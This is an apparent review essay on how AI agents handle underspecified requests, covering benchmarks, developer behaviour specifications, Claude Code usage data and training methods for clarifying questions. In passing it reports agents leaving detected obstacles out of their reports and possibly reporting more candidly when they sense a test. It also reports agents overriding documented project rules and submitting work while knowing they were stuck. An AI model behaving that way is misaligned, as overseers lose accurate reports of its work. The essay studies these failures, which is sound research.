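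Forcing an agent to ask questions doesn't ensure that it asks about the right thing. To test whether more asking would help, Li and colleagues reran GPT-6 Astra with a rule that it must ask at least one question before acting. Its score on the rewritten requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421. On tasks that change something, such as sending an email, its score with the original instruction fell from 0.583 to 0.472, because the simulated user replied with constraints that weren't part of the task.

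Most of the drops in score had causes besides missing information. Li and colleagues examined the 1,230 runs that scored lower than the same model's run with the original instruction. In 59.9% of them, the agent acted on what the user had mentioned but still got at least one requirement wrong. Only 17.1% lost points solely on requirements the user never mentioned, where asking a question would most obviously have helped. The 59.9% may also include some cases of ambiguity, because an agent that misread a request counted as having acted on it.

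In another 11.2% of the losses, the agent did little wrong. In one run, a simulated older user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer to a freelancer. MiniMax M3 stopped before sending the offer, and the user rated the result 5 out of 5, but the checker failed the run because the site showed no offer. A model trained with that checker as its reward would learn to send the offer without waiting for the user's approval.

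### Finding out instead of asking

In most of the cases so far, the user could supply the missing information. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that users often don't know everything their task requires, and that an agent should work out the rest from the project.

In their main example, the checkout of an online shop keeps timing out, and the owner tells the agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that when a payment times out, it has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that follows the instruction will charge customers twice. Asking the owner is unlikely to prevent this, so the agent needs to read the logs. If it asks whether to retry failed payments, the owner will say yes, because the owner thinks the payments failed.

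Liu and colleagues studied 100 conversations from SWE-chat, a collection of real exchanges between users and coding agents. In 56 of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later in those conversations.

That figure overstates how many requirements an agent could have inferred by reading the project carefully at the start. The annotators counted a requirement as inferable if evidence for it had appeared at any point before the user stated it, including errors that the agent's own work had produced. People who know how a conversation continued may also overestimate how predictable it was. The annotators didn't think the agent could have inferred the other 48% of the added requirements, many of which the user could presumably have supplied if asked.

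Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, TiGanEval, around cases like the payment example. It has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements. The user's first instruction covers at most two of the five, and in 39% of tasks it covers none. The agent can discover every requirement by reading the files, checking the records of past runs or running its own experiment. It can also ask the simulated user, who understands only part of the task and says "I do not know" when a question goes beyond that. After a failed delivery, the user reports a visible consequence, such as a double charge, and the agent can try again, up to four deliveries in all.

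The table shows the share of tasks in which four of the models met all five requirements.

| Model | Complete instruction | Partial instruction, first delivery | Partial instruction, within four deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1% | 10.9% | 31.3% |

Across the eight strongest models, success on the first delivery was 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction. As in HiL-Bench, all-or-nothing scoring enlarges the difference. The share of individual requirements that the models met fell by 23 to 43 points, which is still a large drop given that the models could have obtained all the missing information.

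The models met 16 to 34 points more of the requirements on the first delivery when they were prompted to treat the instruction as evidence of what the owner needed than when they were prompted to follow it literally. Liu and colleagues tested a separate planning phase, in which the agent was prompted to ask clarifying questions before making large assumptions. It didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models they tried it on, and Kimi K3's fell from 21.9% to 17.2%. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

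Many agents failed to act on evidence they already had. In an audit of 100 failed attempts, 21 agents ran a test on past records and got output showing the problem, but never changed the code in response. Another 25 replaced a rule documented in the project with their own. Claude behaved similarly in HiL-Bench, where it recognised that it was stuck but submitted anyway.

*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that agents miss unstated requirements when they have nobody to ask. It tested three coding agents, each with six models, on 163 real changes to software projects. The agents completed 31.5% of the tasks on average. In most combinations of agent and model, the most common failure was missing something that the request implied but didn't state, which accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs.

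In one of these requests, the problem was that importing a TSV file (a table with columns separated by tabs) removed spaces the user wanted to keep. The unstated requirement was to leave the import of CSV files, which use commas, unchanged. A careful programmer might well infer that, but some requirements may have been impossible to infer, because Zhou and colleagues listed them with the help of the developers' finished code and the discussion around it, which the agents couldn't see. *SWE-RPG* therefore can't show how often investigation would have been enough and how often the agent needed to ask a person.

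### Why the two views are compatible

HiL-Bench and TiGanEval don't contradict each other, although the first seems to show that agents should ask more and the second that they should ask less and investigate more. Their results differ because the missing information is in different places. For HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues kept only gaps whose answers the agent couldn't find in the project, so an agent that investigated perfectly but never asked would fail nearly every task. The same agent could pass every task in TiGanEval, because Liu and colleagues kept only requirements that it could find in the project. An agent that asked excellent questions but never opened a log would do badly in TiGanEval, because the user doesn't have the answers.

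Neither benchmark can show how often an agent should ask in practice, because that depends on how often the missing information is in the project rather than known only to the user. Estimates differ widely. The user had the missing information in only about 11% of the customer-service steps that Li, Zhang and colleagues classified, while up to 48% of the later requirements in the SWE-chat conversations may have needed the user's input.

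Ambig-SWE lies between the two. Its simulated user has the whole issue, but an agent can also recover some of the missing details by reproducing the error or reading the code. The two Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and then asked about the behavior the user wanted. DeepSeek-V2 asked immediately, often about implementation details that the person reporting the bug wouldn't know.

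Looking first can also raise questions that the agent couldn't have asked at the start. In the payment example, suppose the agent reads the logs and finds that some customers had paid for orders the shop never sent. The logs don't show whether those customers should get their goods or a refund. The agent can ask the owner, who didn't know there was anything to decide until the agent found the payments.

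## What do developers want, and what do deployed models do?

Benchmarks show how agents handle gaps that researchers put in the tasks. Developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. There is now also some data on what happens when real people give those models unclear requests.

### What the documents ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the first version, from 2024, whether the model should ask a question depended mainly on whether a person was there to answer it. In a live conversation, the model was supposed to ask rather than guess when a request was materially unclear. If a program would receive the output, then by default the model was supposed to answer without asking.

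In February 2025, OpenAI replaced this with a guideline to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. It allows four responses to an unclear request: make a reasonable assumption without mentioning it, make one and state it, ask first, or decline. The model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of taking more time or asking for input, which is roughly the earlier decision rule without numbers. The guideline favors attempting the task, but if an uncertain detail could significantly change the result, the model should usually indicate what it assumed. For the customer report, that means delivering the 90-day version with a note, or asking first if the user is available and the two readings seem about equally likely.

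OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives more specific advice for agents, which should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world. They should choose reversible actions where they can and avoid unpleasant surprises, but balance this against finishing quickly. An agent told to delete inactive customers' records could therefore archive them first.

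In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its AI model, Claude. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request and to seek clarification when the ambiguity is genuine. On long tasks that Claude carries out on its own, waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to avoid the delay, such as asking a question while continuing to work, or making its choices clear and reversible. It should be especially careful before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile.

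The two companies' advice differs most when nobody is available to answer. Under OpenAI's 2025 guideline, questions cause more trouble when a program will process the output, since the program may expect a particular format. The model should then usually proceed, but if a mistake would do too much harm, it should stop and explain why. Anthropic's constitution also lets the model ask a question and keep working. For an overnight report, Claude could send the user a question, build the 90-day version in the meantime, and keep the filter easy to change. Flagged assumptions can also cause formatting problems. A note at the bottom of a spreadsheet helps a person but may break a program that expects only rows of customers, so the agent would have to put the note elsewhere.

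Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). An agent that lacks permission to delete records must therefore leave them alone. The draft is less helpful when the agent has to interpret "inactive", because both readings may be within the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

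OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values in October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people want. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. That seems reasonable for ambiguous requests, since no list of rules could cover every meaning of "inactive". But testing whether a model used good judgment is harder than testing whether it asked when a request was materially unclear.

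None of these documents guarantees the behavior it describes. OpenAI aims to write the Spec up to about three months ahead of its current models, and acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behavior that conflicts with it, as a single-turn checker could. The Spec leaves out training recipes, so readers can't tell how much training conflicts with it. Guideline-level defaults are also easy to override. If a company tells its customer-service agent never to ask follow-up questions, the agent will have to guess more often.

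### How often Claude Code stops to ask

The best public data on asking in real agent work comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which studied Claude Code, its coding agent. The study's unit is a *turn*, which begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes, Claude asks a question, or the user interrupts. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions, so Claude rated the complexity of each user's goal and classified the reasons for stopping. The comparison across levels of complexity covers 500,000 interactive sessions.

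On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted more on complex goals, but their rate rose more slowly. Cosmic, a software company, reports that on the most complex goals Claude asked a question in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%.

Anthropic reads the increase as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. That may be right, but longer turns could produce much of the same pattern. An agent with a 1% chance of asking at every step, however clear the task, would ask in about 5% of turns that could last five steps and about 18% of those that could last twenty. Its rate of asking would more than triple without any judgment about the task. Longer turns should also lead to more interruptions, so the slower rise in interruptions is mild evidence that length doesn't explain all of the increase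 in questions, though users may also have stopped watching.

The rate also doesn't show whether the questions were needed. Suppose 200 of 1,000 turns contain a gap that only the user can fill, and an agent asks one question in each of 164 turns. If 150 of those questions concern the gaps, one per gap, the agent has 91% precision and 75% recall. If only 14 do, it has 9% precision and 7% recall. In both cases, the agent asks in 16.4% of turns. HiL-Bench can measure this difference because its builders know where the gaps are, but nobody has that information for ordinary Claude Code sessions. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude plans before it acts, could affect the results.

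The reasons for stopping are more informative. They come from a separate sample of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions, and the list covers only common reasons.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was too slow, had stalled or was doing too much | 17% |
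| To clear up a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They already had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were explicitly about vague or incomplete requests, but that probably understates how often Claude asked a clarifying question in the sense used here. The stops counted as offering a choice between approaches could easily include questions about what the user meant, such as "Should I filter by last purchase or by account closure?" They could also include questions the user may not care about, such as which of two programming libraries to use. The share of clarifying questions is between 13% and 48%, depending on how many of the choices were about what the user meant.

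In the largest category of interruptions, users supply missing context or corrections. When a user supplies missing context, Claude may have been working on an unstated assumption that it could have avoided by asking a question. Some of the corrections, though, must have concerned ordinary mistakes.

All these sessions were interactive, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. A question causes little delay when the user has been waiting less than a minute and is probably still at the keyboard. By early January, the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes, and far more work could be wasted if Claude asked only at the end of one of those. Experienced users let Claude act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, so they had fewer chances to catch a wrong assumption early. But they also interrupted more often, in about 9% of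 turns compared with 5% for newer users.

Anthropic also says that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, and it encourages other developers to do the same. So at least one major developer trains this habit deliberately rather than leaving it to depend on what its checkers happen to reward. The study doesn't compare versions of Claude with and without this training, so it can't show how much the training contributes to Claude's tendency to ask.

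### Leaving obstacles out of the report

An agent that finishes without asking can still report what it assumed and what went wrong. However, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same as the older model on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

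A missing file can lead to a silent assumption, even though it isn't an ambiguity. Suppose the customer database should come with a file of account closures, but the file is missing. The agent filters by last purchase instead and doesn't mention the change in its report, so the user has no reason to suspect that it looked for closures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relates from OpenAI's system card that the models had detected the obstacles they left out, so better detection wouldn't have helped. Many of Claude Opus 4.6's failures in HiL-Bench were of the same kind.

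OpenAI found that additional instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, but people who use the models without those instructions don't get the benefit. The models can evidently report obstacles when told to, much as some agents in Ambig-SWE asked more questions when the prompt encouraged them to. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. If it reports more candidly when it recognizes a test, omissions could be more common in ordinary use than in the tests.

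### Vague requests in ordinary chat

Coding agents are a special case because their users are mostly programmers. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations with Claude's consumer chatbot from April and May 2026 and found that people mostly give it loosely specified requests. On a specificity scale where 1 is a vague, high-level goal, the most common score was 2 and the average was 2.74 (the paper gives the top of the scale as 5 in one place and 6 in another). Requests were about 21% more specific when the stakes were high than when they were trivial, so people apparently take only somewhat more care when a mistake matters.

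Shao and colleagues also looked for *friction*, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress toward their goal. It occurred in 49.7% of conversations, with these causes:

| Source of the friction | Share of conversations with friction |
|---|---|
| The user left something out and the model misread the request | 42.0% |
| The model alone, for example through a lack of ability or a made-up fact | 38.6% |
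| The user alone, almost always by leaving something out | 19.4% |

The first row implies that Claude misread an underspecified request in about 21% of all conversations. This is the closest thing to an estimate of how often a chatbot's guesses go wrong in everyday use. It doesn't show how many of those guesses were silent. It also doesn't show how often Claude guessed correctly from an equally vague request, since correct guesses would cause no friction and so wouldn't appear in the table.

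A wrong guess that nobody noticed might not appear either. If the user takes the report with closed accounts removed, says thanks and leaves, the conversation looks like a success. Even for high-stakes work, people used Claude's output without changes in 13% of conversations, though some may have edited it afterwards. The definition of friction also includes rounds of clarification, so a good question could count as friction. A model that asked more questions wouldn't necessarily score better on this measure, even if its users got better results.

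The labels also need to be treated with caution. Claude classified the conversations and the Stanford researchers saw only totals, so nobody could check the labels against the original conversations. The researchers developed each classification on ten public conversations, revising the instructions until agreement with human labels rose from 56% to 100%. Ten conversations is a very small test, and agreement on examples used to tune the instructions is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. Anthropic (2026), which describes the programme that supplied the data, acknowledges that some of the programme's classifications worked well on public conversations but produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. The 21% is therefore a rough figure, and the classifier may too readily label a request as unclear when the user complains about the response.

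Users generally tried to fix the problem. In 49.7% of the conversations with friction (the same figure as above, by coincidence), they directly corrected the misunderstanding or supplied what was missing, and in 22.3% they reworded the request. Direct repairs led to a productive outcome 61.8% of the time. A message such as "No, I meant closed accounts" takes the user some effort, but it records the intended reading, which the first request left out.

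## Can models learn to ask from how the conversation turns out?

When a model asks a question, the user's answer comes after the model's first reply, so a reward based only on that reply can't reflect the answer. Several training methods therefore continue the conversation, usually with a simulated user, and score the result. In most of them, asking raises the model's reward only if it leads to a better result than guessing would have. A model that asks a good question but then builds the report badly can therefore receive a lower reward than one that guesses without asking.

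### Labels from later turns

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect, like Shaikh and colleagues, that preference labels based on a single reply put clarifying questions at a disadvantage. They propose that each rater answer the clarifying question and see what the model does next before choosing the reply they prefer.

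In their experiments, simulated users replaced raters. The questions came from AmbigQA and the larger set of Google questions behind it, and each question had one simulated user for every correct answer annotators found. Each user replies to a candidate clarifying question based on its reading of the original question, and the model then answers each user. The candidate's score is the share of users who get the answer assigned to them. A direct answer is the same for every user, so its score is the share of users whose assigned answer it matches. If a clarifying question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins, which discourages unnecessary questions. DPO then trains the model on these rankings.

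Suppose two simulated users request the monthly report, one for each reading of "inactive". The model could deliver the 90-day report or ask.

| | 90-day report | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|
| Users satisfied after the first reply | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Final result for the user who meant 90 days | Right | Right |
| Final result for the user who meant closed accounts | Wrong | Right |
| Users satisfied at the end | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

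A label based on the first reply ranks the report higher, while a label based on the outcome ranks the question higher.

This assumes that the model builds both reports correctly once it knows what the users want. If a user answers "closed accounts" and the model then filters on the wrong column, only the other user is satisfied. Asking then scores the same as answering directly, and the direct answer wins the tie. If the model gets both reports wrong after asking, the question scores lower than the direct answer. The question is equally good in all three cases, but its label also depends on how well the model did the work that followed.

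The labels also favor asking more than the value-of-information rule would. A question is penalized only in a tie, so it wins however small its advantage. Each reading also gets one simulated user, no matter how common that reading is. If nine out of ten real users meant 90 days, the direct report would satisfy those nine but would still score one out of two.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,960 AmbigQA questions. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the final answers. The third row shows the result with an existing reward model trained on preferences between single replies.

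| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, with added training on first-reply preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, with added training on outcome labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on outcome labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

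Among the models that always ask, those trained on outcome labels scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than those trained on first-reply preferences. The outcome labels clearly led to more useful questions, but they did much less to teach the models when to ask. The Llama 2 model that could choose asked for clarification on about 56% of the questions. Its F1 was 24.3, barely higher than the 23.4 it would have scored by asking equally often at random. Its choices agreed with the human ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

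Part of that disagreement is intended. Outcome labels teach a model to ask when it can use the reply. A model that knows neither the premiere date nor the release date of the first Harry Potter film gains nothing by finding out which one the user wants, even though the question is ambiguous.

The measured gains from asking may also be too high. For questions with only one correct answer, always asking raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3, although there should have been little to clarify. GPT-4 played the user and knew the target answer. Zhang and colleagues counted a GPT-4 reply as a failure if it contained that answer, but other replies could still have included hints that a real user, who doesn't know the answer, couldn't give.

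### Three other ways to score the outcome

Three methods from 2024 and early 2025 also train on simulated conversations, but each optimizes something different.

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to ask questions that make an ideal response more likely. GPT-4 wrote the ideal response to each request, given a fictional user's full background and tastes. The model being trained, Mistral 7B, had to ask a simulated user for this information. It held ten conversations per request and trained on the one that made the ideal response most likely. After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred its responses to the original model's on 72% of requests.

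This score depends on whether the conversation contains the right information, not on whether the model uses it. Andukuri and colleagues found that a version trained only on the questions lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions, so they also trained the model on its own responses. Better questions alone weren't enough. When the original model wrote responses based on the trained model's conversations, its win rate peaked at 57% and then fell back to 50%. Zhang and colleagues later found that a similar probability score did worse than checking the final answers for all three of their models, though only slightly for Llama 3.

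*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), which trains a model on both its choice between asking and answering and the outcome of that choice. ACT needs conversations in which every turn is labeled with the right action. The model writes its own reply to a turn, and if it answers when it should ask, or asks when it should answer, DPO treats the reply as the worse of a pair. If the action matches the label, a simulated user continues the conversation, and the reply counts as the better one only if the final answer is close enough to the correct one.

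In an experiment with 50 training conversations from PACIFIC, the set about company accounts, the model chose between asking and answering almost as well without the simulated continuation as with it (an F1 of 81.4 instead of 82.2), but the F1 of its answers after a question fell from 57.2 to 50.1. The model apparently learned when to ask from the labels and how to make better use of the reply from the outcomes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ACT treats the labels as objective, although people often disagree about which questions are ambiguous.

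Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, optimized a score for the whole conversation:

$$R = S - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + J$$

Here $S$ measures success at the task, the middle term penalizes long conversations, and $J$ is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how interactive the conversation was. The method scores a reply by simulating the next few turns several times and averaging the results.

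In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code that also converts everything to lowercase and removes common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another reply asks about choices like these first. A judge rating immediate helpfulness preferred the code. A test of whether each reply completed the task gave both zero, because the code was wrong and the question included no code. When the method also counted the next two or three turns, the question scored much higher.

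Because $J$ rewards interactivity in *CollabLLM*, a question can raise the score without improving the result. This may have encouraged the model to ask some unnecessary questions. Wu and colleagues tested a trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions about short passages. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training, but it also did not directly answer 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. Still, in a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, those who used the trained model took 10.4% less time than those who used the original model and 15.6% less than those who used a version prompted to ask questions.

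### Putting a price on questions

None of these methods lets a user say how annoying a question is. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, included the price in the model's prompt and trained it to behave accordingly. The reward is

$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \cdot n_{\text{questions}} - \beta \cdot n_{\text{words}}$$

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, $\alpha$ is the penalty for each clarifying question, and $\beta$ is the penalty for each word in the final answer. An $\alpha$ of 20 corresponds to $c = 0.2$ on the earlier scale, where a correct report was worth 1. Besides asking or guessing, the model can answer several readings at once, which takes more words.

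One of the examples in the prompt asks when the first Harry Potter came out in the US, which could mean the book (1998) or the film (2001). Suppose that the readings are equally likely, that the model knows both dates, and that a single date takes one word while an answer with both takes 15. The expected rewards are then:

| Prices | Guess one date | Ask, then answer | Give both dates |
|---|---|---|---|
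| $\alpha = 10$, $\beta = 0.1$ | 49.9 | 89.9 | 98.5 |
| $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 1$ | 49.0 | 98.9 | 85.0 |
| $\alpha = 60$, $\beta = 5$ | 45.0 | 35.0 | 25.0 |

The best response is to give both dates in the first row, ask a question in the second, and guess in the third. The penalty for asking in the third row is higher than any that Berant and colleagues used in training.

In *collaborative self-play*, one language model plays a user whose intended meaning is hidden from the assistant, and another plays the assistant. Both earn the reward when the user gets the right answer. Berant and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B for both roles but trained only the assistant. They generated many conversations for each question under different penalties, trained the assistant on the best ones, and repeated this for three rounds. The assistant could ask at most one clarifying question.

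Luck affects the reward, which makes it hard to choose the best conversations. With the settings in the first row, an assistant that guesses the right date scores 99.9, more than it could score by asking or by giving both dates. Keeping only the highest-scoring conversation would therefore teach the assistant to guess, just as a single-turn checker does. To avoid this, Berant and colleagues group the conversations by their sequence of actions, such as "ask, then answer", and average each group's reward over all the readings, which gives guessing a score of 49.9. They pick the sequence with the highest average and only then select individual conversations to train on.

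This grouping improved the results, although perhaps not for that reason. After one round of training, the average reward on ambiguous AmbigQA questions was 2.0 with grouping and −11.5 without it. Accuracy was slightly higher without grouping (18.4 against 17.3), so the lower reward came entirely from larger penalties for questions and words. Those penalties would have been smaller if the assistant trained without grouping had mainly learned to make short guesses. Luck can also favor responses that lead to more questions or words, which may be what happened here. On PACIFIC, grouping made a difference of only about one point.

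Training made the assistant respond to the penalty. The table compares how often it and two Gemini models asked a question on AmbigQA. The Gemini models, now about a year old or more, received the penalties and the reward formula in a prompt but no extra training.

| Model | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma 2 9B | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
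| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as the penalty for asking rose, when it should have asked fewer. Gemini 3 Flash did ask fewer, but it cut back less than the trained model. The trained model also adjusted smoothly to penalties it hadn't seen in training.

Berant and colleagues also identified the questions where raising the penalty $\alpha$ from 0 to 20 should change whether the model asks. On AmbigQA, the model made the right change in 45% of these cases, and 49% of the changes it made were right. On PACIFIC, the figures were 62% and 58%. The penalty therefore has a more reliable effect on how often the model asks than on which questions it asks about.

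A model's knowledge limits how much it can gain from asking. On ambiguous AmbigQA questions, forcing the untrained Gemma to ask before answering raised its accuracy only from 14.3 to 16.3, because it often didn't know the answer even when it knew which interpretation was meant. A penalty of $\alpha = 2$ for asking was enough to cancel this average gain. On PACIFIC, where the assistant could read the answer in a document, asking raised accuracy from 52.3 to 62.7. After training, the model's average reward on PACIFIC's ambiguous questions was 54.3, compared with 45.5 for the untrained model when it always asked and 42.4 when it never did.

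The penalties $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can also reflect some differences in stakes. Dividing both by ten has the same effect on the model's choice as making a correct answer matter ten times as much. But like an ordinary checker, the formula can't represent a deletion that is worse than doing nothing. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring the penalties from users' preferences or feedback, but leave that for future work.

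### When one question isn't enough

Assigning credit to each question is harder when a task needs several, because the first may be useless without the second. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, study this with shopping conversations from the SIMMC 2.1 dataset. A customer asks something like "What size is that jacket?", and the model has a list of the objects the customer could mean, with their brands, prices, sizes, reviews and positions. At each turn, the model can ask about one attribute or name an object, which ends the conversation. It can ask up to three questions, and a scripted user always answers them accurately.

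The model scores +1 for choosing the right object and −1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question it asks. Suppose there are four equally likely jackets and each question rules out half of those that remain. Guessing immediately has an expected score of $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$. One question gives the model an even chance of guessing correctly, so its expected score is −0.1 after the deduction. Two questions identify the jacket, for a score of 0.8. The second question therefore adds 0.9 to the expected score, compared with 0.4 for the first.

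To find out how many questions each conversation needs, Khebour and Krishnaswamy wrote a program called the *oracle*, which knows the right object and always asks about the attribute that best narrows the list. Of the 2,483 test conversations, 1,701 need no questions, 550 need one, 184 need two, and 48 need at least three or can't be resolved.

They compared four ways of training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Supervised training teaches the model to imitate the oracle's choice at every step. The other three methods start from the supervised model and learn from the reward. GRPO samples four complete conversations and compares their total rewards. ArCHer adds a critic, a second component that estimates the value of each turn separately. BACE, their own method, freezes the supervised model and trains only a small component that chooses between a question and an answer the frozen model has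 written.

The first three rows show how often each model asked the same number of questions as the oracle before answering. Figures for GRPO, ArCHer and BACE are averages over five runs.

| | Untrained | Supervised | GRPO | ArCHer | BACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs one question | 15.5% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 97.8% |
| Needs two | 4.9% | 89.1% | 70.2% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Needs three or more | 6.2% | 66.7% | 35.0% | 34.2% | 83.3% |
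| Average reward, all conversations | 0.486 | 0.938 | 0.926 | 0.918 | 0.940 |

The untrained model did worse than a policy of never asking, which earned 0.584. Most of the model's questions didn't clarify anything, and many were offers to add something to the customer's cart.

Models trained with GRPO and ArCHer did well when one question was enough, but did worse than the model they started from when they needed to ask more than one. In one GRPO run, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 of the 11,035 training conversations. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the test conversations that needed at least two. Such conversations made up only 9% of the test, so its average reward was still 0.881, and a developer who watched only the average could easily miss the problem.

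The results are worse on the development set of 960 conversations than on the test set. The development averages imply that one of the five GRPO runs asked no questions in any ambiguous conversation, whereas every run asked in all of the ambiguous test conversations. The difference is hard to explain, since both sets of results come from the same point in training.

The way GRPO scales rewards may have contributed to the failed run. Suppose a conversation needs two questions, and three of the four attempts ask both and answer correctly, earning 0.8 each. The fourth asks one question and guesses between two jackets. It earns 0.9 if it is right and −1.1 if it is wrong, so guessing earns −0.1 on average, far less than the 0.8 for asking again. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives a lucky guess an advantage of about +1.73 and an unlucky one about −1.73. These cancel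 out on average, so such groups don't discourage the model from guessing. If two or three attempts guess, guessing does get a negative advantage on average. If all four guess, there is no attempt with a second question to compare them with. This can't be the whole explanation, because the other four runs used the same formula and mostly kept asking second questions.

GRPO also gives every turn of a conversation the same advantage. If the model asks a useful question and a redundant one and then answers correctly, training reinforces both questions equally. If it asks two useful questions and then names the wrong jacket, training discourages both. One response, covered in a later section, is to reward each question separately.

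ArCHer's critic should help here because it values each turn separately, but the results were no better. The ArCHer model's most common error was to answer when it should have asked one more question. In one conversation with eight candidates, five were the same jacket in different places. After two questions, the models trained with GRPO and ArCHer had narrowed the list to two, and both then named the wrong one. The supervised and BACE models asked a third question and answered correctly. ArCHer was still improving when training ended, so a longer run might have reduced the difference.

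Supervised training avoids the credit problem because the oracle labels every step. It also had better data. Khebour and Krishnaswamy added 18,600 synthetic conversations to the supervised training, all of which needed at least one question. The other methods trained only on real conversations, and fewer than 2% of those needed three questions. Without the synthetic data, the supervised model's reward was only 0.908, so the comparison doesn't show that supervised training is generally better than learning from outcomes. Supervised training also needs an oracle that knows what the user wants, and the behavior it teaches doesn't change with the penalty for asking a question.

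BACE's lead over supervised training is small. In the 48 hardest conversations, it named the right object after the right number of questions 27 times, compared with 23 for the supervised model. But its results were very stable, and all five runs ended within about 0.001 of each other. In over 99% of its decisions, it followed the simple rule of asking as long as more than one candidate remained.

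That rule works because the model starts with a complete list of candidates. When the customer's reference is clear, the list contains only one object, so the model can determine whether to ask just by counting the candidates. The study therefore tests whether a model stops asking at the right time, but not whether it can detect an ambiguity.

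## Can the questions themselves be rewarded?

When a reward covers a whole conversation, training reinforces a redundant question along with the useful one next to it. Scoring each question separately avoids this, but it requires a standard for a good question. For that standard, researchers have used a list of gaps that people deliberately put in the task, a complete version of the request, the correct answer, or another model's rating of the question. The choice affects what the model learns and which tasks it can learn from.

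### Paying for each gap

HiL-Bench comes with a list of the gaps in every task, so Trinh and colleagues could also use its tasks for training. A model would receive its Ask-F1 score only once, at the end of a task, which gives it little guidance about individual questions. They therefore split the reward into smaller parts. A question that targets a planted gap earns 0.3, and an irrelevant or repeated question loses 0.1. At the end, the agent also earns the share of the gaps it found:

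$$R = 0.3\,n_{\text{hit}} - 0.1\,n_{\text{miss}} + \frac{|B_{\text{found}}|}{|B|}$$

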